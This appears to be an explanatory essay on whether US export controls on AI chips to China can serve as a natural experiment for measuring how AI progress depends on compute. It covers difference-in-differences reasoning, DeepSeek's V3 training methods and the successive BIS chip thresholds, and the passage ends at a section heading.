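# Why US chip export controls are a confounded natural experiment in compute scarcity

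## What the export controls restrict and what a natural experiment requires

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and until January 2026 officials reviewed most applications with a presumption of refusal. Chinese AI companies lost legal access to hardware that their American competitors could still buy. Many people who study AI treat this as a test of how much progress depends on computing power, or "compute". If compute matters a great deal, the companies that lost access to it should have slowed down. Economists call such an event a natural experiment, in which something outside the researcher's control changes one group's circumstances but not another's, so the researcher can compare the two.

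### What AI chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and building or using one consists mostly of multiplying and adding those numbers. AI chips are processors that do many of these calculations in parallel. The best known, including the H100, come from the American company Nvidia. Researchers express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak processing speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the world's stock of AI compute, measured this way, tripled in 2025.

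Companies that develop AI models ("labs") need chips for training, experiments and inference. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters using large amounts of data until the model performs well. Labs run many experiments before a big training run to find out which methods work. Inference means running the finished model each time a customer uses it.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs, which produce the released models, accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and for 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's over roughly the following year. The rest of the spending went on experiments, generating artificial training data and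 models that the labs never released. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in total, against $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax, so the pattern seems to hold at very different scales, though the error bars are wide. These figures exclude the compute used to serve users. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, and $2.7 billion on inference.

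A lab that is short of chips has some choice about what to cut. It can keep its main training run at full size while running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers, and its published models might look much the same for a while.

Better methods partly make up for a lack of chips. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), the compute needed to reach a given level of capability currently falls by a factor of about three each year. But researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods, so restricting chips may slow this progress too. Sam Winter-Levy made a similar point in a Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussion of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that had just released an impressive model trained on fewer chips than observers expected. With more chips, he argued, the company could still run more experiments, generate more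 data and deploy its models more widely.

### What an export control is

An export control is a rule that forbids the sale of specified goods to specified foreign buyers without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for AI chips. It requires a licence for chips above set performance thresholds. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that the restrictions apply to companies headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, even when they operate elsewhere.

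CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes the initial round of controls as restricting both the advanced chips that train and run AI models and the equipment used to manufacture them. The controls therefore limit the chips China can buy now and its ability to make its own later. Before 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, American policy had allowed firms throughout the chip supply chain to sell a range of products and services to China.

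The government has changed the rules repeatedly. The main rounds are:

- October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
- October 2023: BIS extended the restrictions to less powerful chips and to more countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* sets out.
- December 2024: BIS closed loopholes and further limited China's imports of chipmaking tools, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).
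- January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports, it later decided not to enforce.
- April 2025: the government began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and it allowed sales again that summer.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in exchange for a payment to the government, an arrangement that the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines.
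- January 2026: BIS replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200, subject to conditions that the law firm Baker McKenzie summarises.
- November 2026: BIS issued a rule on rented compute, meaning chips in data centres outside China that Chinese firms use over the internet without owning them, which Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes.

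### The number that forecasters want

OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Spending is unlikely to triple every year for long. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) lists power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits. Forecasting what AI will look like in 2032 therefore requires some idea of how slower compute growth would affect progress.

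The compute elasticity expresses this as one number. Suppose that

rate of progress = k × (compute)^β

where the rate of progress might be the number of points that labs gain each year on an index of AI capabilities, and k stands for everything else that affects it, such as the number and skill of the researchers. The exponent β is the compute elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of progress for a one per cent change in compute, with the other inputs fixed. If β is 0, compute makes no difference. If β is 1, a lab that loses half its compute progresses half as fast. With a β of 0.5 the same lab keeps 71% of its former pace, and a lab with only a fifth of its compute left keeps 45%. With a β of 0.2 those figures rise to 87% and 72%.

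Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) show how much this matters in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a system completes with a given reliability. In their model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the lab's algorithms, and algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. As a result, if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. When they used OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, the forecast arrival of systems that complete month-long tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

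Those delays depend on the assumption that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits the improvement of algorithms. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out by construction AI systems taking over the research and speeding it up without more chips. The paper tests one part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts, but the paper does not treat this as decisive.

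Their model also shows a limit of the simple formula. In the model, ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve, so a single permanent cut in compute slows a lab at first, but the lab then returns to its old pace from a lower position. They estimate that about half of this adjustment takes only months at the current growth rate of compute. If they are right, a researcher who looks soon after the cut sees slower progress, while one who looks two years later sees a fixed gap and a normal pace. The two researchers would calculate different values of β for the same labs. (Their model uses λ for the exponent on experimental compute and β for the rate at which ideas become harder to find.)

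Ordinary data on labs have not settled the question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied the related question of whether researchers can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their analysis estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that a lab short of chips could largely compensate with people. A second version, which accounted for experiments needing more compute as models grow, gave an estimate indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the lab could not compensate at all. They had 27 observations, and much of the variation came from labs scaling up over time. Labs also choose how much compute to buy, and a lab with good prospects tends to buy more chips and hire more people at once, which makes the effects very hard to separate.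 A change in compute that someone else imposed, for reasons unrelated to the lab's prospects, would be much more informative.

### The experiment that nobody can run

Ideally, a researcher would toss a coin for each of forty similar labs to decide which ones lose compute. On a date fixed in advance, those labs would lose exactly half their compute, and nothing else about them would change. The researcher would then measure every lab's progress for several years. Because the labs were assigned at random, any sizeable gap in progress between the two groups would be the effect of the lost compute, and β could be calculated directly from the size of the gap.

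There are nowhere near forty labs at the frontier, and no company would give up half its chips for an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a smaller version, in which a lab gives its teams random amounts of labour and compute, but note that this is expensive. It would be cheaper to use AI labour instead of human labour, and cheapest to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the compute. A trial on teams would still not show what happens to a whole lab, because teams use one another's results and build on the same models.

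The export controls resemble a rough version of the forty-lab experiment. The loss of compute is the treatment, the amount lost is the dose, Chinese labs are the treated group, and the labs that kept their access, mostly American ones, are the comparison group. But the Chinese labs were not chosen at random, and they differed from American labs before October 2022.

### Difference-in-differences

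Economists have a standard method for groups that differ from the outset. They measure each group before and after the treatment, and then subtract one change from the other:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) illustrates the method with Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, which some states expanded and others did not. The change in insurance coverage in the states that did not expand Medicaid serves as an estimate of how coverage would have changed in the other states without the expansion.

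Here is an invented example for AI labs, in points gained per year on a capability index:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated labs | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Comparison labs | 11 | 17 | +6 |

The effect is 2 − 6 = −4 points a year. Someone who looked only at the treated labs would conclude that losing compute did them no harm, since they sped up. Someone who looked only at the "after" column would put the damage at 5 points, but 1 point of that gap existed before the treatment. The method assumes that without the treatment the treated labs would also have gained 6 points and reached 16, which is called the counterfactual. If the treated labs lost exactly half their compute, then (1/2)^β = 12/16, so β is about 0.42.

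### The conditions that the method needs

The subtraction gives the effect of lost compute only if the treatment has a clear start and a known dose, nobody acts in anticipation of it, treating one group does not affect the other's results (no interference), nothing else changes at the same time, and the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The invented figures show how much each condition can matter.

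The estimate of β depends on the start date. If the shortage began only halfway through the "after" period, the figure of 12 is an average of a normal pace of 16 and a slower pace of 8, so the true effect is −8 and β is 1 instead of 0.42. The estimate also depends on the dose, which the formula for the effect does not contain. The same loss of 4 points implies a β of 0.71 if the labs lost a third of their compute, and 0.18 if they lost four-fifths.

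Anticipation distorts the "before" figure. Labs that expect to lose access to chips may train models sooner than planned. If this raised their earlier pace from 10 to 12, the estimated effect would grow from −4 to −6, even though the loss of compute did no more harm. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows formally that, under certain assumptions, the standard estimate mixes the effect of a policy with the effect of expecting it.

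*Breaking Down the Lockdown* (2022), a study of stay-at-home orders during the Covid-19 pandemic, states the condition of no interference as the requirement that spillovers between the groups be zero. Suppose that the comparison labs bought the chips that the treated labs could not, and sped up from 16 to 17 as a result. One of the 4 points would then be a gain for the comparison labs, not a loss for the treated ones. Interference can also hide a loss. If the treated labs made up for missing chips by copying the comparison labs' methods, the measured slowdown would be smaller than if they had nobody to copy.

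The subtraction removes any change that affects both groups equally, such as a new training technique that everybody adopts, but not a change that affects only one group. If investors withdrew from the treated labs in the same month that the chips stopped arriving, the estimate would combine the effects of both, and no amount of data on the labs' progress alone could separate them.

Parallel trends is the most demanding condition, because it requires that the groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment, which nobody observed. The groups can start at different levels. Researchers usually check whether they moved together before the treatment, but that check is weaker than it looks. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) points out that an earlier divergence may come from anticipation, from trends that were never parallel,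 or from both.

The estimate also depends on the choice of scale. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) notes that parallel trends can hold for a quantity and fail for its logarithm. In the example, equal gains in points put the counterfactual at 16. The comparison labs sped up by 55%, so equal percentage gains would put it at about 15.5 and lower β from 0.42 to 0.36. The difference is small because the groups started close together, at 10 and 11. If the treated labs had started at 5, their counterfactual would be 11 with equal gains in points and 7.7 with equal percentage gains.

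## Three conclusions drawn from the same record

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Both came close to the best American models on many tests, and DeepSeek reported training V3 on only about 2,000 chips. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day. Within weeks, analysts had drawn opposite lessons about the export controls. Some thought the chip shortage was holding Chinese labs back, and that DeepSeek would have done better still without it. Others thought Chinese engineers had learned to do more with fewer chips because of the shortage. Several in the first group also thought the controls had hardly begun to work, so the record could not yet show much either way.

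### Fewer experiments, smaller models, fewer users

In *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), RAND researchers Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argue that compute scarcity does harm. They compare training a model to a chemical experiment, in which a lab tries many mixtures and discards the failures before it finds a formula that works. A lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, has less room to scale up the methods that work, and can run the finished model for fewer people. They argue that serving fewer people hurts research as well as sales, because a lab that can run its models at scale can use them to generate more training data.

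Gregory Allen reaches a similar conclusion in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He relies mainly on DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told an interviewer in July 2024, "Money has never been the problem for us." The problem, Liang said, was "bans on shipments of advanced chips".

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers and Liang, describes a network that could in theory have connected 16,384 chips. According to the paper, DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". The larger number is the network's technical limit, so it does not tell us how many chips DeepSeek would otherwise have bought. Because testing every new technique at full size would have cost too much, the engineers tested each one on small models, made a few adjustments at a larger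 scale and then put everything into one full-size run.

In July 2026, a transcript leaked of a meeting Liang held with investors that May. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, report that DeepSeek investors confirmed it was genuine, while the company did not respond. According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, Liang called computing power the biggest constraint and said the main gap with the United States was in resources, not know-how. Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA* reports that he put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their compute. He said DeepSeek's stock was equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives a wider range of 6 to 18 months for the Chinese industry.

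Liang also gave an example of a model DeepSeek could not build. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time. According to OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, he estimated that training a model that uses 800 billion would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. He gave the figure in conversation, not in a published calculation.

Liang's 2026 remarks deserve some caution because he was speaking to investors, and a shortage of chips is a more comfortable explanation for a gap than a shortage of talent. His 2024 interview is harder to discount, because he said in it that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money soon. But in the published accounts of both occasions, he doesn't estimate how much faster DeepSeek would have moved with more chips. Nearly every lab wants more of them, and CSIS repeats Larry Ellison's story of a dinner at which he and Elon Musk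 begged Nvidia's chief executive for a larger allocation.

Not all research needs many chips. In the extracts presented in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said that research on chain of thought, in which a model reasons in steps before it answers, takes very few chips and mostly needs ideas. R1 was a model that reasoned this way.

Allen also cites the widespread outages DeepSeek suffered in early 2025, when it stopped accepting new sign-ups for a time. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it far more likely that the company had run short of computing capacity. He may well be right. However, CSIS also mentions that OpenAI had to limit the use of GPT-4.5 because it lacked chips, so a capacity shortage does not distinguish a lab under export controls from one that is simply popular.

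### Scarcity as a spur to efficiency

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) states the opposite view bluntly: "Scarcity fosters innovation." It argues that companies with plenty of compute feel less pressure to use it well, and that DeepSeek's engineers looked for better methods because they knew they could not keep filling buildings with the best chips. Those methods will still be useful when China learns to make its own advanced chips. The controls may therefore be accelerating Chinese progress, though part of this argument depends on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, wrote that the United States had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation.

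Researchers had made a related argument before V3 appeared. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, studied Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese technology company Tencent released in November 2024 along with its training code. Tencent stated that it had trained the model on the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia could still legally sell in China. Gupta and colleagues checked the code for signs of the hardware:

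- The code calls a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips.
- It uses a compact number format, bfloat16, that Nvidia first supported in the generation of the A100, the H100's predecessor.
- It lets chips share memory directly across servers, a feature that Nvidia enables only on data-centre products.

These signs point to a modern Nvidia data-centre chip but do not distinguish an H20 from an H100. The researchers rely on Tencent's statement to make that distinction. Tencent had openly named restricted chips in work on other models, so it is less likely to have been hiding them here.

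Gupta and colleagues attribute Tencent's success to software. Hunyuan-Large is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many sub-networks, only a few of which process any given piece of text, which reduces the computation needed for a model of a given size. Tencent also used the bfloat16 number format, which saves memory and speeds up training, and DeepSpeed, a library that splits a model across many chips. Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software can overcome limits on hardware.

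This is good evidence that a rich company can train a strong model on weaker chips, but much weaker evidence that scarcity produced anything new. Google publicly introduced bfloat16 in 2019, Microsoft wrote DeepSpeed, and labs everywhere use such tools. Gupta and colleagues themselves observe that American university labs save compute in the same way because they cannot get good chips either.

It is also unclear how much of a handicap the H20 was. Gupta and colleagues, relying on a hardware news article, put its performance at three-quarters of the H100's. Lin and Heim of RAND put its computational performance at 6.7 times worse, which would make it about 15% of an H100. The RAND figure fits the comparison of peak processing speeds that researchers use to calculate H100-equivalents. The H20 has more memory, 96 gigabytes against the H100's usual 80, and memory matters a great deal in training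 large models. If the H20 had three-quarters of the H100's performance, Tencent had little scarcity to overcome.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

V3 offers a better test, because DeepSeek developed several techniques of its own and published them. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, at a rate of 3.7 days per trillion tokens. The engineers break down the training as follows:

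| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which teaches the model to respond as users want | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

With all 2,048 chips running, the total comes to about 57 days.

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3 is an estimate, which its engineers calculated by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price. They said it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. CSIS says it also excludes post-training, but DeepSeek's breakdown includes that. Denain and Wu found that final training runs account for 10% to 23% of research compute at three other labs. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research compute for V3 would have cost roughly $24 million to $56 million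 at the same rental price. Owning the hardware costs far more. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, which CSIS cites, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company spent $1.63 billion on servers.

Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100, in response to the export controls. The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data more slowly with the other chips in its server, at 400 gigabytes a second compared with 900 for the H100, according to Zhao and colleagues.

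Slow connections matter because V3 is too big for one chip. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the data for each token had to travel to the chips that held the experts it needed, and back again. Without countermeasures, the engineers found, communication would have taken about as long as computation. They made several design choices in response:

- They avoided tensor parallelism, a common method that divides a single calculation among several chips, because it works badly when those chips have slow connections.
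- They limited each token to four servers. A token uses eight specialised experts, which might otherwise sit in eight different servers. Under the limit, its data goes to at most four, and the chips inside each server then pass it on over their faster direct connections.
- They wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets chips compute on some data while they transfer other data, so that they spend little time waiting.
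- They wrote low-level code that sets aside up to 20 of each chip's processing units to manage the traffic, which leaves fewer for calculation.

According to CSIS, the analyst Ben Thompson took choices like these as strong evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, since they suit chips with limited connections. The choices also show that the controls affected what the engineers worked on, but it is harder to show that the controls made DeepSeek more efficient overall. The limit of four servers, for instance, mainly reduces traffic between servers, which uses a separate network that Nvidia did not slow down when it made the H800. A lab with H100s would therefore face much the same bottleneck. The engineers say DualPipe is useful even where there is little communication to hide. The decision to avoid tensor parallelism is most directly linked to the H800's slower connections.

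Other savings in V3 have little to do with the connections between chips, and any lab would want them however many chips it had. The model compresses its stored record of earlier text as it generates more. Zhao and colleagues report that this record takes 70 kilobytes per token, against 327 for a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 516 for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek also did most of its training calculations with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with the usual 16-bit format. Nvidia's chips had supported this for some time, but no developer of a large open model had used it for training.

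CSIS also cites Liang as saying that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, and interprets this as the penalty for using the H800. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with V3, whose engineers claim to have overlapped nearly all communication with computation, so that it added little time. Perhaps the penalty applied to labs without such techniques, or Liang had other disadvantages in mind.

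### Would it have happened anyway?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 contained impressive engineering but did not break with the trend. By his estimate, V3 came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year, so after most of a year one would expect a model as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to cost a third or a quarter as much. He judges V3 to be worse than Sonnet by an amount equivalent to another factor of two in cost, which means an eightfold saving would have been normal. He therefore calls DeepSeek "on-trend at best".

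Outsiders cannot check some of these numbers. If an eightfold saving brought the cost down to $5.6 million, the American model cost about $45 million, but Amodei discloses only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend the export controls. Lin and Heim of RAND give a slower trend, in which better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, with the same adjustment for quality, V3 would be on trend if Sonnet cost about $32 million and ahead of it if Sonnet cost more. Still, if Sonnet cost between $20 million and $60 million, V3 was within roughly a factor of two of either trend.

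Allen argues that every leading lab, American or Chinese, was already looking for efficiency because it had a large financial incentive. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had concentrated on fast and efficient computing before the controls existed. Lin and Heim add that if less compute drove better innovation, startups with few chips would lead the field, instead of companies that have spent more than $500 million on them. This is a fair reply to the claim that scarcity speeds up progress overall, but it doesn't address the more modest claim that scarcity leads a lab to get more out of each chip.

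V3 alone is not enough to establish whether scarcity caused DeepSeek's efficiency. Liang founded the lab in 2023, after the controls began, so there is no earlier DeepSeek to compare it with. Analysts also picked out DeepSeek because it had succeeded. Many other Chinese labs faced the same rules, and if scarcity leads to efficiency, they should have become more efficient too. American labs keep many of their methods secret, and CSIS reports that they had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques, so the published record overstates how far DeepSeek differed from labs with plenty of chips.

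There is also some doubt about how scarce DeepSeek's chips were. Amodei argues that the company was not substantially more constrained than its American rivals. He cites reports that it had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, an estimate that came from SemiAnalysis rather than DeepSeek, and guesses that the major American labs had two to three times as many. If he is right, V3 provides little evidence about scarcity of any kind. But his comparison weights all 50,000 chips equally, and SemiAnalysis counted 30,000 of them as H20s. If an H20 is worth 15% of an H100, DeepSeek had about 24,500 H100-equivalents, and by his guess the American labs would have had roughly four to six times as much computing power.

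Comparing Chinese labs that lost different amounts of compute would be more informative. If scarcity causes efficiency, the labs that lost the most should have improved the most per chip, after adjusting for their engineers' earlier skill.

### A treatment that had barely started

Lin and Heim also argue that export controls need time to take effect, since High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s before the restrictions and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Allen expects the greatest effects as the compute behind leading models grows tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold. Amodei does not think the controls were designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips from reaching China. He expected AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips, a purchase that is hard to hide.

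Supporters of the controls can use this argument to explain away any good Chinese model as a product of the period before the controls worked. But the argument also implies that the gap should widen as the H800s age and American data centres grow. Liang's estimate of 12 to 18 months in May 2026 is longer than Amodei's 7 to 10 months in January 2025, which fits that prediction. However, the estimates are not directly comparable, because Amodei compared particular models and Liang compared companies. Liang was also speaking to people whose money he wanted to spend on chips.

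More years of data would show the effect of a shortage that builds up slowly, but they would also include more policy changes, more money and more new methods. If the difficulty is that several causes act on Chinese labs at once, waiting alone will not separate them.

### Total progress and progress per chip

Scarcity can slow a lab down and make it more efficient at the same time. The formula for the compute elasticity shows why. If the rate of progress is k × (compute)^β, then dividing by compute gives

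progress per unit of compute = k × (compute)^(β − 1)

When β is less than 1, a cut in compute slows a lab's progress but raises its progress per chip. Suppose that β is 0.5 and a lab loses four-fifths of its compute. Its pace falls to 45% of what it was, but its progress per chip rises by a factor of 2.2. The lab gets this increase by dropping its least useful experiments, without inventing anything. So the high progress per chip that V3 appears to demonstrate is what one would expect even if scarcity did nothing but harm.

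The idea that scarcity fosters innovation is about k, the part of the formula that includes the quality of the lab's ideas. If the shortage pushed engineers to find methods that raised k by 30%, the lab would be more inventive but would still run at only 58% of its old pace. For the controls to have sped up its progress, k would have to rise by more than a factor of 2.2. If β were only 0.2, a 38% rise would be enough. The strong claim in Brookings therefore depends on β, the number people hoped to learn from the export controls.

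An induced rise in k would also distort the estimate of β. A researcher who saw the lab running at 58% of its old pace and assumed that k had not changed would calculate a β of 0.34 instead of 0.5. A forecaster who wants to know what happens when compute growth slows for everyone might still prefer 0.34, provided that American labs would respond to a shortage with the same ingenuity. If those labs are already using the methods that DeepSeek found, they have less left to discover, and 0.34 is too low.

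### Where the readings part

The three conclusions rest on different assumptions about the same events:

| | Scarcity held labs back | Scarcity produced efficiency | It is too early to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2022, when Chinese labs lost legal access to the best chips | October 2022, when engineers had to begin adapting | October 2023 at the earliest, when the United States banned the H800 |
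| Dose | Large: DeepSeek had about a twentieth of its rivals' compute, on Liang's figure | Large enough to change how engineers work | Small so far, because labs still had A100s and H800s |
| Other causes | Talent and money were not the main limits | Pressure explains the gains better than talent or the general trend does | Old stocks and gaps in the rules still hide the effect |
| Outcome | The best model a lab can build, and how many people it can serve | What a lab achieves with each chip | The gap once training needs far more chips |
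| Counterfactual | With more chips, the same labs would have been closer to the United States, or even ahead | With more chips, they would have been less inventive | The paths with and without controls have only begun to separate |

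## The rules changed repeatedly, so there is no single starting date

A before-and-after comparison needs a single starting date, but the official texts support several, including October 2022 and October 2023. Each round of controls covered different goods, and some rounds undid earlier ones.

### October 2022: a chip had to reach two limits

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first rule took effect in stages. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment began on 7 October, a licence requirement for Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips began on 12 October, and a licence requirement for AI chips began on 21 October. Some companies faced restrictions before any of these dates. The rule codified licence requirements that BIS had already imposed on certain chip and equipment makers through "is informed" letters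 to individual companies (Hogan Lovells, 2022). Nvidia received one covering the A100 and H100 in late August.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of the rule's limits. The first was a score of 4,800 on a measure of processing speed that BIS later named total processing performance. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers just reaches the limit. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second for the links between chips.

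Chinese companies could still buy a chip that stayed under either limit, and they kept the chips they already owned.

### October 2023: processing speed and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced new limits on 17 October 2023, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set 17 November as their effective date. On 23 October, however, the government told Nvidia that the restrictions on its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). Nvidia therefore needed a licence to sell the H800 to China 25 days earlier than the official date.

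In the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the limit on link speed, so any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to get the power of a few large ones, so it added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a total processing performance of only 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92.

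A lower tier covered somewhat weaker data-centre chips. A chip fell into this tier if its total processing performance was between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could export these chips to China without a licence if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days.

The rule also reached beyond China. Nvidia (2023) told investors it would need licences for sales to countries including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS generally presumed it would approve these licences unless the buyer was a Chinese company operating there.

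### How the H800 and the H20 stayed legal

The table applies both sets of limits to five Nvidia chips. The speeds are Nvidia's published peak figures for the versions it sells for large servers. The H20's density assumes the H100's area of 814 square millimetres, since Nvidia derived the H20 from the H100.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 limits: 4,800 and 600 GB/s | October 2023 limits: 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 |
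|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Legal | Licence needed |
| H800 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Legal | Licence needed |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Legal | Legal |

The A100 is 4% above the 2022 limit on processing performance and level with the limit on link speed. The rule restricted only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could make legal versions of the A100 and the much faster H100 by slowing their links and leaving their processing speed alone. The H800, the legal version of the H100, had more than three times the processing performance that BIS had set as its limit, but its links ran at only 400 gigabytes a second. This gap in the rule lasted about a year. The H800 was on the market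 for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls.

After BIS removed the condition on links, Nvidia cut processing performance instead of link speed. The H20 has the H100's full link speed but only about 15% of its processing performance. Its processing performance of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins, and its density of 2.9 is below that tier's other threshold of 3.2, so Nvidia did not have to notify BIS.

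None of these limits covered how fast a chip reads its memory. When a lab runs a finished model, the chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory, and the H20 does this faster than the H100. The Institute for Progress puts the H20 20% ahead of the H100 at inference, though well behind it in training. A lab that could buy only H20s therefore lost most of the H100's speed in training but may have lost nothing per chip when serving users.

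### Memory, chipmaking tools and a rule that never applied

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that every leading AI chip needs, along with more chipmaking tools. This made it harder for China to produce its own AI chips, but it barely changed what Chinese labs could buy from Nvidia. According to the Institute for Progress, BIS controlled the memory when a company sold it separately but not when it came inside a finished chip, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China. The plans also leaked nearly six months before the rule took effect, which gave Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, time to stockpile.

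BIS issued two more rules in January 2025. One required chip factories to check more carefully who their customers were, after the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) for Huawei through shell companies. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but BIS abandoned it on 13 May.

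The diffusion rule is hard to classify as a treatment. It had almost no direct legal effect, but for four months companies had to plan as if it would apply. Chinese labs that rented chips in the affected countries may have signed contracts earlier than they otherwise would have, or found data-centre owners more reluctant to rent to them. A researcher who omits the rule would miss these reactions, but counting it would mean measuring the effect of an expectation, because the rule never caused a shortage.

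### The H20 and H200 reversals

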